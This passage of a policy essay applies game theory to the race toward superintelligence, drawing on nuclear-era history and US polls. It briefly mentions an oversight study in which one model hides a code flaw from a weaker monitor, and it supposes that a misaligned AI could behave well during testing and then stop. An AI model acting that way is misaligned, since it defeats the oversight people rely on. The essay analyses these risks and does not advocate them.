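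On the enmity scale, the crossover is the gap in value between one's own success and a world without advanced AI. If someone thinks a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, they value the world without AI at 0.9 and should be willing to join a pause when the risk is above 10%. One commenter on the post suggests that winning could be at least as good as a disaster is bad, because the winner could shape the whole future by its own values. The commenter also suggests that leaders who hope AI will cure ageing have a personal reason to hurry. If either point moved leaders far enough, Ash's 50% would be about right.

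L does not appear in the formula, because nobody can lose to a rival who has paused. The post concludes that the fear of losing, however intense, cannot turn this trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but it assumes each side knows that the other has paused.

### How sure each side must be

In practice each side has to guess, and the fear of losing then matters a great deal. The following calculation, which uses the post's payoffs but is not in the post, shows this. Suppose W is 1, D is −20 and q is 10%. The crossover is about 5%, and q is above it, so this is a trust dilemma.

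If the other side pauses, racing is worth −1.1 on average and pausing 0, so pausing is better by 1.1. If the other side races and L is −1, racing is worth −2.0 and pausing −2.9, so pausing is worse by 0.9. A side should therefore pause if the other is more than 0.9/(1.1 + 0.9), or 45%, likely to pause. The table repeats this calculation for worse defeats and gives the enmity for each, e = (W − L)/(W − D).

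| Value of losing (L) | Enmity (e) | Payoff from pausing alone | Payoff if both race | How sure a side must be that the other will pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | −2.9 | −2.0 | 45% |
| −20 | 1 | −20.0 | −10.6 | 90% |
| −40 | 1.95 | −38.0 | −19.6 | 94% |

A side that thinks defeat is a tenth as bad as extinction (an enmity of 0.1) can reasonably pause even if it thinks the other is slightly more likely to race than not. A side that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction (an enmity of 1) needs to be 90% sure that the other will pause. Most of the increase in required confidence happens below an enmity of 1, so it matters much less whether a side thinks defeat is even worse than extinction. Ash's worry about a rival who builds in secret therefore does not rule out an agreement, but it raises the standard of proof that the agreement has to meet.

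AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of Katzke and Futerman's paper, claims that the worse the consequences of racing are, the more willing states will be to accept imperfect verification. This holds if the consequence is disaster, but not if it is defeat. In the middle row of the table, making a disaster twice as bad (D = −40) lowers the confidence needed from 90% to 75%, while making defeat twice as bad raises it to 94%. If both become twice as bad, as they would for a state that always ranks them equally, the confidence needed falls only from 90% to 86%.

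On that realist ranking, if the risk of disaster is 10%, the figure cannot fall below about 82%, however severe the disaster. A higher risk lowers this minimum, to 54% at a risk of 30% and 33% at a risk of 50%. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race could also end in war or domestic tyranny, which would push the total risk well above 10%. Their case for relaxed verification depends on that reply, because catastrophic consequences are not enough by themselves to support it.

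### Why a worse disaster favours restraint here

In Tan's model, the cost of a disaster cancels out because the rival deploys anyway. The same happens in the game above if the other side races. The advantage of racing over pausing is then

(1 − q)(W − L)/2

which does not contain D, because the risk of disaster is the same whether one side races or both do. If the other side pauses, the choice is between 0 and (1 − q)W + qD, so the size of the disaster matters and the size of a defeat does not. A mutual pause removes the danger, so a worse danger makes it more attractive.

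A government deciding whether to race or pause has to consider how likely its rival is to pause. If the risk of disaster is 10% and the rival is equally likely to race or pause, making defeat one unit worse affects the decision 4.5 times as much as making disaster one unit worse. If the government is 90% sure that the rival will pause, making defeat worse has only half as much effect as making disaster worse. A government can therefore sincerely believe that extinction would be far worse than losing and still race because it thinks the rival will never stop. Evidence that the rival might pause could influence such a government much more than an argument that extinction is even worse than it thought.

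D cancels only if a second racer adds nothing to the risk. Suppose instead that the risk is 10% when one side races and 20% when both do, because two racers push each other to cut corners. On the enmity scale, racing against a rival that is certain to race is then worth 0.8(1 − e/2), and letting it race alone is worth 0.9(1 − e). These are equal at an enmity of 0.2. Below that, a side should pause even if it is certain that its rival will race, because the reduction in risk outweighs the lost chance of winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race against an opponent who is certain to race, partly because extinction may be much worse than an adversary's dominance. In this example, how much worse it is determines whether a side should race.

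### When a pause only delays the contest

The games so far assume that if both sides pause, nobody ever builds superintelligence and nobody loses. Roussel and colleagues treat a pause as a period of maximum safety after which somebody still wins. Either state may race or pause. Besides the winner's advantage and the cost of a catastrophe, C, the outcome depends on three things:

- the capability gap, which is the front-runner's lead over the laggard;

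- σ, which they describe as technological uncertainty;
- safety, which is complete for a state that pauses, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

They take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers and acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it only makes the winner harder to predict. It is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness, so luck matters more when σ is larger.

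Racing makes a state faster. If two states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, each has a 50% chance of winning if both pause, but a state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time. An appendix gives the cost of catastrophe above which this temptation is not worth the risk. For a winner-takes-all race, a state should pause in response to a pause if

C ≥ (1/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

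where P is its chance of losing if both pause and exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. With equal states and σ at 0.1, the right-hand side is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or 1.59. A mutual pause can hold if a catastrophe is at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a state to pause even when its rival is racing, C has to be at least 8.86.

These thresholds correspond to enmities of 0.39 and 0.10, and they separate three of the four "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe. Both states race if enmity is above 0.39 (*Preemption*). Either a mutual pause or a mutual race can last if it is between 0.10 and 0.39 (*Trust*). Both states pause, whatever they expect of each other, if it is below 0.10 (*Safe Harmony*). If σ is 0.2, the two enmities rise to 0.57 and 0.32, because sprinting is less likely to change who wins.

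*Subversion*, the fourth world, arises only when the states are unequal in strength. Suppose the front-runner leads by 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and σ is again 0.1. At enmities between 0.22 and 0.43, the front-runner pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and does not want to cause a catastrophe. Its pause makes the gamble of racing attractive to the laggard, which races and raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

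In the simpler game, where a pause meant that nobody would ever lose, two states with an enmity of 1 could keep up the pause if they trusted each other enough. In this game, equal states with an enmity above 0.39 cannot keep it up even if they trust each other completely, because each still has a 50% chance of being dominated when the pause ends. A treaty may therefore need to settle who will build superintelligence afterwards and how they will share the benefits, as well as how long the pause will last. Roussel and colleagues find that when the winner gains a smaller advantage, the prospect of a less harmful catastrophe is enough to make a pause stable.

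In this game, unlike in Tan's, the severity of a catastrophe affects a state's choice even when its rival is racing. A state that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning against an equal rival, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. Pausing therefore reduces the total risk a little, and this reduction matters more when the catastrophe would be worse.

Roussel and colleagues think that since 2023 governments have come to see loss of control as more harmful. They point to open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the founding of national AI safety institutes, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. This is evidence that governments take the danger more seriously than they did, but it is little evidence of how they rank it against defeat, and the thresholds depend on that ranking. Roussel and colleagues still describe the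 current situation as mainly competitive. They also note that the model treats each state as a single decision-maker, although a governing party facing an election may care more about the next four years than about the country's long-term interests.

### When cheating starts the race

Fear of a rival's victory makes states slower to trust a treaty, but it can also discourage them from breaking one. In *Part III* of a report on AI chips that could prove how their owners were using them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) analyse a treaty between two powers. If one side cheats, the other eventually notices and an unrestricted race begins, in which the cheater has a head start.

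They set the value of keeping the treaty at 1 and the value of winning the race at 1.5. Losing the race and a disaster are both worth 0, so enmity is 1. If the race carries a 10% risk of disaster, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 multiplied by the cheat's chance of winning. It pays only if that chance is above 74%. Aarne and Petrie think inspectors could detect cheating quickly enough to keep the odds well below that. (They also give a level of risk above which cheating never pays, but the printed formula is wrong. With winning worth 1.5 it gives 67%, whereas the correct figure is 33%, so the treaty is more robust than they say.)

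Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that accounting for this preference would make cheating more tempting. The effect can be large. If enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, a rival's victory is worth 0.75, and a state needs only a 48% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile, so even a tiny head start would be enough.

Low enmity can therefore help or hurt an agreement. It makes a state more willing to sign, because being deceived would be less bad, but it also makes the state less afraid of the race that would follow a breach, and so less deterred from cheating. The second effect matters only if a breach would start a race that the cheating state might lose. If a state could cheat secretly until it had won, fear of its rival would give it no reason to comply.

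### Racing without a reason to race

Losing the race is less severe in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) wrote for the policy research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff A, and the other receives B for the benefits of adopting the technology once it exists. Both payoffs are positive, so the losing country still benefits from AGI and is not conquered.

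Even so, both countries may accelerate when they would be better off slowing down together. Abraham and colleagues find that acceleration is likely if the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of hurrying. If the risks outweigh the advantage, both countries may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. A valuable prize is therefore enough to cause a race if the risks seem small, even when neither country fears subjugation. Reassuring a country about its rival's intentions would not remove that motive. Root (2026) similarly concludes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, that adding existential and systemic risks to his model could create conditions for cooperation.

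These results all concern incentives, and people may not act on their incentives. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that hurrying is not necessarily good for companies and states just because they do it. She compares them to chess champions who play chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, which is a poor strategy for winning anything.

Her main image is of several cities, each trying to drag a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies bring in theirs. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so a city has little reason to want the biggest horse just because its neighbours are bringing in their own.

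The distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing large risks on everybody else, and to justify giving up on agreements because rivals will never stop. Both justifications require that racing is in the rivals' interest. If the rivals are mistaken in thinking so, somebody might be able to persuade them.

The Trojan horse analogy captures the risk of disaster better than the risk of defeat. A side that pauses AI development could still be defeated by a rival whose AI avoids disaster and brings economic gains, if the rival spends those gains on military power. How much this should worry the side that pauses depends on how likely those gains are and how much military power they would buy.

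### Whether losing would mean subjugation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how much of an army it would buy. Their argument begins with a prisoner's dilemma that represents the view of people who favour racing, and then changes the payoffs one at a time:

| Outcome for one side | Advocates of racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting decisive advantage | After counting the benefits of cooperation |
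|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result is a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the numbers to matter, not their size.

The payoff for a mutual race falls because solving the alignment problem would deal with only one of several dangers. A ruler could misuse an obedient system, a frightened rival could start a war, a series of disruptions could overwhelm society, or people could hand over power to AI step by step because each step was convenient. A race also makes safety research less useful, because a test that reveals a dangerous system helps only if the developer can stop without falling too far behind.

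The payoff for racing alone falls because of their doubt, mentioned earlier, that being first is enough for domination. The winner might have to reach level 30, say, while everyone else is at level 15. They give several reasons to think such a lead would be hard to get:

- Military power depends partly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced too slowly for factories to turn them out overnight.
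- Progress at the frontier may become steadily more expensive, while followers can catch up cheaply by training their own models on a leader's answers.
- State spies could steal the leader's model. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies were at about level 2 or 3 when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025, and only level 5 would reliably keep out the best-equipped states.
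- A rival that was falling behind could resort to sabotage or a military strike.

If these doubts are justified, the payoff for holding back alone should also be higher than 0, the value that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave unchanged. A winner who cannot dominate the loser gains less, but the loser also loses less. If the payoff for holding back alone were above 1, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival who was racing, and no trust would be necessary.

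Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on enmity. Suppose subjugation has an enmity of 1, merely coming second has an enmity of 0.05, and there is a 30% chance that the winner's lead would be decisive. The average enmity is then about 0.34. In the earlier calculation, with a 10% risk of disaster and the same value for winning, the confidence a side would need before pausing falls from 90% to 74%.

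The four reasons are not equally reassuring. Slow factories and easy imitation would protect a loser even if it did nothing aggressive. Theft and sabotage protect only a loser willing to use them. A military strike could also start the war that Katzke and Futerman fear, so a loser that used one to escape subjugation would risk another kind of catastrophe.

The best reply to these doubts is that a small lead could compound once AI systems did most AI research. In a very fast version, called an *intelligence explosion*, a lead of a few months could put one side many levels of capability ahead before anyone else caught up. If much of the improvement came from better algorithms rather than more chips, progress might avoid the rising costs that slow it today. The leader could also use its systems to improve its security, making theft harder when it mattered most.

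Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a decisive strategic advantage requires somebody to stay in control, and that an intelligence explosion would make this less likely. A developer that rushed through many levels of capability would have little time for testing at each one, and might end up with a system that dominated everyone, including its makers. This is a good reason to expect fewer victories and more disasters. But enmity (e) measures how bad a rival's victory would be if it happened, and a rival that kept control through an intelligence explosion would have a large enough lead to make subjugation possible. Someone who expects an explosion therefore has reason to raise q, which favours a mutual pause, but much less reason to lower e.

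## How the comparison was made about nuclear weapons

In 1942 the physicists planning the American atomic bomb had to consider whether it might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the world, while also fearing that Germany would build one first. During the Cold War, philosophers argued about whether to risk nuclear war or a Soviet victory.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The worry began at a small meeting in Berkeley led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy from fusion might then ignite the surrounding air, and the fire might spread until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and warn Arthur Compton, the Nobel laureate who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago.

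Compton described the conversation in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, which Polborn quotes. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis", he wrote, than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The remark reached a wide audience in 1959 through a magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who said she had interviewed him. In the Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Philip Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations match the memoir almost word for word. That doubt does not affect the remark, since it appears in the memoir.

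Compton did not stop the project. He and Oppenheimer pressed on while their colleagues worked out how large the danger was. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the fullest version of the calculation, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up in a secret Los Alamos report in 1946. A fire in the air can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates:

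1. To estimate the gain, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as readily as their physical size allows, and that each fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that any likely reaction could supply. Where they were uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption.
2. To estimate the loss, they worked out how much of this energy passes to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so that energy escapes and cannot heat more air.
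3. They divided the loss by the gain to get a "safety factor" for each temperature. If it is above 1, the fire goes out.

The safety factor was above 1 at every temperature they considered. It fell to about 1.6 at around 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees, whereas a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees. According to the report's abstract, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, a bomb able to reach such temperatures would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, X-rays would carry off extra energy by colliding with electrons on their way out, an effect Compton had discovered.

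The report appeared a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. Before the test, the physicists relied on earlier estimates by Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Wiescher and Langanke think the physicists could not call ignition strictly impossible, because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In the early 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure this, and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity's, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

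In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the idea that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere "absolute nonsense". He said that he examined Teller's suggestion soon after hearing it and found the reaction extremely unlikely, and that Teller and Oppenheimer quickly agreed. Compton kept worrying because he never saw the calculations. At the Trinity test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but Bethe worried only that a component he had helped design might not work.

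People now cite this history as a precedent for reckless AI development. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* discusses one example, a comment by the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao on the 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier*. Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the atmosphere but ran the test anyway, and he feared that competition with China would lead to similar risks. If Bethe is right, the scientists in charge of the theory had ruled out the danger before the test, so Trinity is poor evidence of what people would do if they still thought the danger was real.

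### What Compton's threshold implies

According to Buck, Compton said he would have abandoned the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and it turned out to be slightly less. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probability.

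Even if Compton never set this limit, one can work out how bad someone who did set it must think a German victory would be. That person is indifferent to building the bomb when the risk of extinction from building it equals enmity (e) times the reduction in the chance of a German victory. None of the historical accounts gives Compton's estimate of that reduction, so the table uses several values.

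| Reduction in the chance of German victory | e if the limit is 3 in a million | e if the limit is 1 in 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| From 100% to 0% | 0.000003 | 0.0000003 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.00003 | 0.000003 |
| 1 percentage point | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

Suppose the bomb would have reduced the chance of a German victory by 10 percentage points. A limit of three in a million then implies that extinction is about 33,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. Someone who cared only about people alive in 1942 could hardly defend that ratio, since the Nazis were murdering millions of them, but it is easier to defend if future generations count too. If humanity could otherwise have a billion good years, an e of 0.00003 means that Nazi rule is as bad as losing 30,000 of them. That is equivalent to a one in 33,000 chance that Nazi rule would have been permanent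 and left the future worthless.

Compton may not have had any such ratio in mind. He may have named a tiny number only because he wanted the risk to be practically zero. Read literally, his remark about slavery rules out accepting any chance of extinction, which implies that e is 0.

Polborn calls it "pure fantasy" to think that anyone could have calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere so exactly. In any given model of the explosion, the atmosphere either ignites or it does not, so the probability has to come from doubt about whether the model is right. The explosion in one early hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had calculated, because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, an ingredient of the fuel, would hardly react. Polborn suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic estimate. If the risk was 1% and the bomb reduced the chance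 of a German victory by 10 percentage points, building it made sense only for someone with an e of at least 0.1.

An estimate of 1% seems too high for the 1946 calculation. An error would have had to be large enough to outweigh both several assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger and the enormous gap between the temperature of the explosion and the temperatures where the safety factor was low. 1% is a more reasonable guess for the summer of 1942, when the physicists had only just thought of the problem.

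Compton's comparison also leaves out what would have happened if Germany had built the bomb. If an atomic explosion could ignite the air, a German bomb would have done it too. Giving up the American project would then have saved humanity only if the Germans failed to build a bomb or discovered the danger themselves. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and getting no clear answer. Polborn takes Speer to mean that this uncertainty contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. Nautilus instead attributes the decision to German scientists' doubts that they could finish one in time to affect the war.

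The Americans did not know that Germany had largely given up on building an atomic bomb. Preston (2017) reports the historian Mark Walker's conclusion that Germany had no realistic chance of producing one, because it never committed the necessary resources. Bethe considered the hydrogen bomb terrible but worked on it because he assumed that German scientists would have had the same idea.

Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test. By then the bomb could no longer prevent a Nazi victory, so by Compton's stated comparison, no risk of extinction was worth taking. The project had begun because of Germany, but it continued with Japan as the target. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, but almost everyone else stayed.

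### Russell against Hook

By 1958 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and many people thought a war between them could end human life. That year the British philosopher Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued in the American magazine *The New Leader* over whether it would be better to be "red" or "dead". Russell wanted both sides to agree to disarm. But if the Soviet Union refused every reasonable agreement, he would rather the West disarm alone than risk a war of extermination, even if disarming led to communist rule over the world.

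Russell's main reason was that tyranny, unlike extinction, eventually ends. He argued that Genghis Khan was as cruel as any modern dictator, but his grandson Kublai was a civilised ruler. Communist rule might soften in the same way, and people who survived it could recover what they had lost. In terms of the earlier formula, Russell thought r, the chance that the regime would end or reform, was high enough to make e small however bad the regime was at first.

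Hook disagreed on moral and practical grounds. He argued that survival was not the highest value, because people who will do anything to stay alive will betray every person and principle they care about, and a life preserved that way is not worth much. This suggests an e close to 1 or above it. He also argued that the West did not have to choose between the two disasters. If it was willing to fight, the Soviet leaders would probably not attack, and it could keep both peace and freedom. Announcing that it would rather surrender than fight would invite an ultimatum.

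Hook's practical argument works even for someone whose e is low. By the definition of enmity, a country with an e of 0.01 should surrender to avoid any risk of extinction above 1%. An enemy who knew this could make demands by creating a slightly larger risk, though it would have to be willing to take the same risk, since it would die in the war too. The country might therefore be safer if its enemy believed that its e was higher. In the AI race, openly admitting that one fears extinction more than defeat could instead make one safer if the race is a trust dilemma, because a rival that believes the admission has less reason to race.

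Hook and others accused Russell of inconsistency, because in the late 1940s he had wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Russell replied that circumstances had changed. When only one side had the bomb, a war would have been dreadful, but humanity would have survived it. He could recommend the opposite policy without changing his view of whether extinction or Soviet rule was worse, because the probability of extinction had risen.

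Later events partly supported each man's view. Soviet rule in Eastern Europe proved reversible, since the countries there regained their independence after about four decades. But the Soviet Union always had powerful rivals. If it had ruled the whole world, it would have faced no competition from richer and freer countries, and its subjects would have had nowhere to escape to and no other system to compare it with.

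As Hook predicted, the West avoided both war and surrender. This does not show that the risk of war was small, because peace would still have been the most likely result if deterrence had carried a 30% chance of nuclear war over the whole period. Surrender might not have removed the risk, since communist states could fight one another. The Soviet Union and China, both armed with nuclear weapons, clashed on their border in 1969.

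### Choosing without reliable numbers

The philosopher Gregory Kavka turned the dispute into a problem of rational choice in *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980). He considered whether the United States should keep its nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union or give them up unilaterally. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Keeping the weapons risks nuclear war. Giving them up risks Soviet domination.
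2. Nuclear war would be the worse disaster, but domination is more likely if the United States disarms than war is if it does not.
3. Nobody has reliable numbers for how bad the disasters are or how likely they are, so nobody can calculate which policy has the better expected value. People can only say which disaster is worse and which is more likely.
4. One rule for such cases is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This favours disarming. But the rule ignores probabilities, and would forbid a tiny risk of the worse disaster even if the alternative made the lesser one almost certain.
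5. A better rule, when every bad outcome is a disaster, is to choose the policy that makes disaster of any kind least likely. Kavka called this the disaster avoidance principle, and it favours deterrence.

Suppose a patient must choose between an operation with a small chance of killing them and a drug with a much larger chance of permanently paralysing them. Doctors can't give exact figures for either risk. Under the principle, the patient should choose the operation. Many people would agree, even if they think death is worse than paralysis.

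Kavka limited the principle to cases that meet certain conditions, one of which is that the disasters are of roughly the same order of magnitude. This condition is essential because the principle, though designed to avoid putting a number on how bad the disasters are, gives the same answer as treating them as equally bad. On the enmity scale, expected value favours deterrence if the chance of war is less than e multiplied by the chance of domination. Kavka's principle favours deterrence if the chance of war is less than the chance of domination, which is the same test with e set to 1.

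The philosopher Douglas Lackey made the expected-value comparison in *Missiles and Morals* (1982). He thought rough estimates were enough to show that unilateral nuclear disarmament would cause less expected harm. An all-out nuclear exchange requires two sides with nuclear weapons, so disarming would rule out the worst outcome. The Soviet Union might still attack or threaten a disarmed America, but a one-sided attack would kill far fewer people than a full exchange, and Lackey did not think it likely. He proposed giving up only nuclear weapons, so the United States would still have conventional forces to resist an invasion.

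Kavka's principle and Lackey's expected-value method can recommend different policies. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence carries a 2% chance of nuclear war, disarmament carries a 20% chance of Soviet domination, and nuclear war counts as 0 on the enmity scale. Kavka's principle recommends deterrence because 2% is less than 20%. Lackey's method recommends deterrence only if e, the loss from Soviet domination as a fraction of the loss from nuclear war, is above 0.1. If e is 0.05, the expected loss is 0.02 from deterrence and 0.01 from disarmament, so Lackey's method recommends disarmament.

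Lackey's method is better if the estimates are even roughly right, because it accounts for how much worse one disaster is than the other. But its answer depends on guesses about what the Soviet leaders would do to a disarmed opponent. A reader who thought domination was 60% likely instead of 20% would reach the opposite conclusion at the same value of e.

McMahan adds the loss of future generations, which a count of deaths leaves out. If that loss matters, extinction and domination are unlikely to be disasters of the same order of magnitude, and Kavka's principle no longer applies.

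This settles the matter in favour of disarmament only if domination would be temporary. Suppose one nuclear war in twenty would cause extinction, so that a 2% chance of war means a 0.1% chance of extinction, and that Soviet domination would deprive humanity of 10,000 good years out of a billion, making e 0.00001. The expected loss from deterrence is then 500 times that from disarmament. But if there were a 10% chance that domination would be permanent and leave the future worthless, e would be about 0.1, and the expected loss from disarmament would be 20 times that from deterrence. Future generations have an interest in avoiding permanent tyranny as well as extinction, so counting them makes the comparison depend more on Russell's claim that tyranny ends.

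### How far the comparison extends to AI

Katzke and Futerman note that the case for racing to superintelligence requires it to resemble nuclear weapons, as a single development that suddenly shifts the balance of power. The atomic bomb did not give the United States lasting dominance, because the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. The owner of a superintelligence that could disarm every rival might not give them four years to build their own. The superintelligence might also keep its owner in power indefinitely, so the collapse of the Soviet Union is weaker evidence about r than it was about the regimes Russell had in mind.

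The Cold War debate also concerned weapons that a country could keep for decades without using, which made possible a long stand-off with neither war nor domination. If Hunter Ash is right that building AGI and firing it are the same act, superintelligence is more like the Trinity test than a stockpile of missiles. Rivals would then have to stop before building it to avoid both extinction and domination by a rival, so a mutual pause would have to replace deterrence.

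Kavka's principle is harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons. In Katzke and Futerman's example, building carries a 10% risk of disaster and abstaining carries a 20% risk that China builds, so under the principle the United States should build. But applying it requires confidence about which disaster is more likely, and people who study AI disagree about that. Someone who thinks loss of control is 80% likely and someone who thinks it is 1% likely will reach opposite conclusions from the same principle.

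Physicists in 1942 could calculate the risk that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which is the clearest difference from the case of AI. They knew which reactions could release energy and how hot air loses it, and where they lacked a measurement they could assume a value that was certain to overstate the danger. Nobody has a comparable theory of which goals an AI will acquire in training, or knows what the most dangerous reasonable assumption would be. A developer can test a system for bad behaviour, but a misaligned system might behave well during testing and stop when it no longer has to.

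The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it* (2025) reported that the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, had called on AI companies to repeat the kind of calculation that came before the Trinity test. He wanted them to calculate the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence, which he named the "Compton constant". His own estimate was 90%. In PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he says it is not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hopes that estimates from several companies using an agreed method would create political pressure for safety rules.

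The research behind the proposal shows how much the proposal differs from the Los Alamos calculation. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark studied whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They used four games, including one in which one model hides a security flaw in code and another tries to find it. From the results they estimated how well supervision would work if each trusted model checked a somewhat stronger one in a chain. They set the overall gap in ability at 400 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a gap at which the stronger player is expected to win about ten games in eleven. Supervision succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three.

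Failure rates of around 90% in three games are close to Tegmark's estimate for superintelligence, but applying the games' results to superintelligence requires large assumptions: that the games resemble real attempts to escape control, that the trend continues far beyond existing models, and that developers will rely on this kind of supervision. Konopinski and his colleagues also had to extrapolate, but they had a well-tested theory of how nuclei and radiation behave. Results ranged from 9% to 52% across the games, which suggests that a different test could give a very different answer.

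A Compton constant could still be useful if it led companies to publish their assumptions for outsiders to check. But a company could not decide what to do from the constant alone, because it measures how likely a disaster is, not how bad a rival's victory would be. The rival's plans also matter, since its system could cause a disaster too. If the constant is 90% for every developer, a developer with an e of 1 should build only if it is more than 90% sure that a rival will build if it doesn't. With an e of 0.1, it would need to be about 99% sure.

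## Surveys, experiments and simulated races

Unlike Russell, Hook and Kavka, most people have not thought hard about whether extinction or defeat is worse. Pollsters have asked them a milder question, whether their country should develop AI carefully or hurry to stay ahead. The polls discussed here are American, so the rival is usually China. Large majorities choose care, though how large depends a good deal on the wording.

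### Safety or the lead

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026. In it, 73% said ensuring safe and responsible AI development was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. Recent news may have increased the majority. A researcher had publicly quit Anthropic that month over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and 69% of respondents had followed reports that major AI companies wanted a slowdown.

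But pollsters had received similar answers in 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters that December. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) covers a national survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American technological competitiveness. The table also includes a March 2025 poll from Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* and the 2025 Axios Harris poll from The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*.

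| Source | Cautious option | Chose it | Fast option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | Strict rules, even if innovation slows | 62% | Fewer rules, even if risk rises | 20% |
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety and data rules, even if development slows | 80% | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 9% |
| The Daily Beast | Get AI right, even if progress slows | 77% | Advance rapidly, despite errors | 23% |
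| Balara | Careful development to manage risks | 80% | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 20% |
| The Straits Times | Safe and responsible development | 73% | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 23% |

In the Gallup survey, 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% wanted to keep the safety rules, at least 59% must have held both views. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports the same combination. In Change Research's survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China. A year earlier, a majority had supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

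None of these pollsters asked whether human extinction or permanent rule by a rival would be worse. Falling behind a rival is much less severe than being subjugated by one, and "safe and responsible" development could mean protecting people's data. Even if respondents had extinction and subjugation in mind, their answers would reveal little about enmity (e), because those answers also depend on how likely they think each outcome is.

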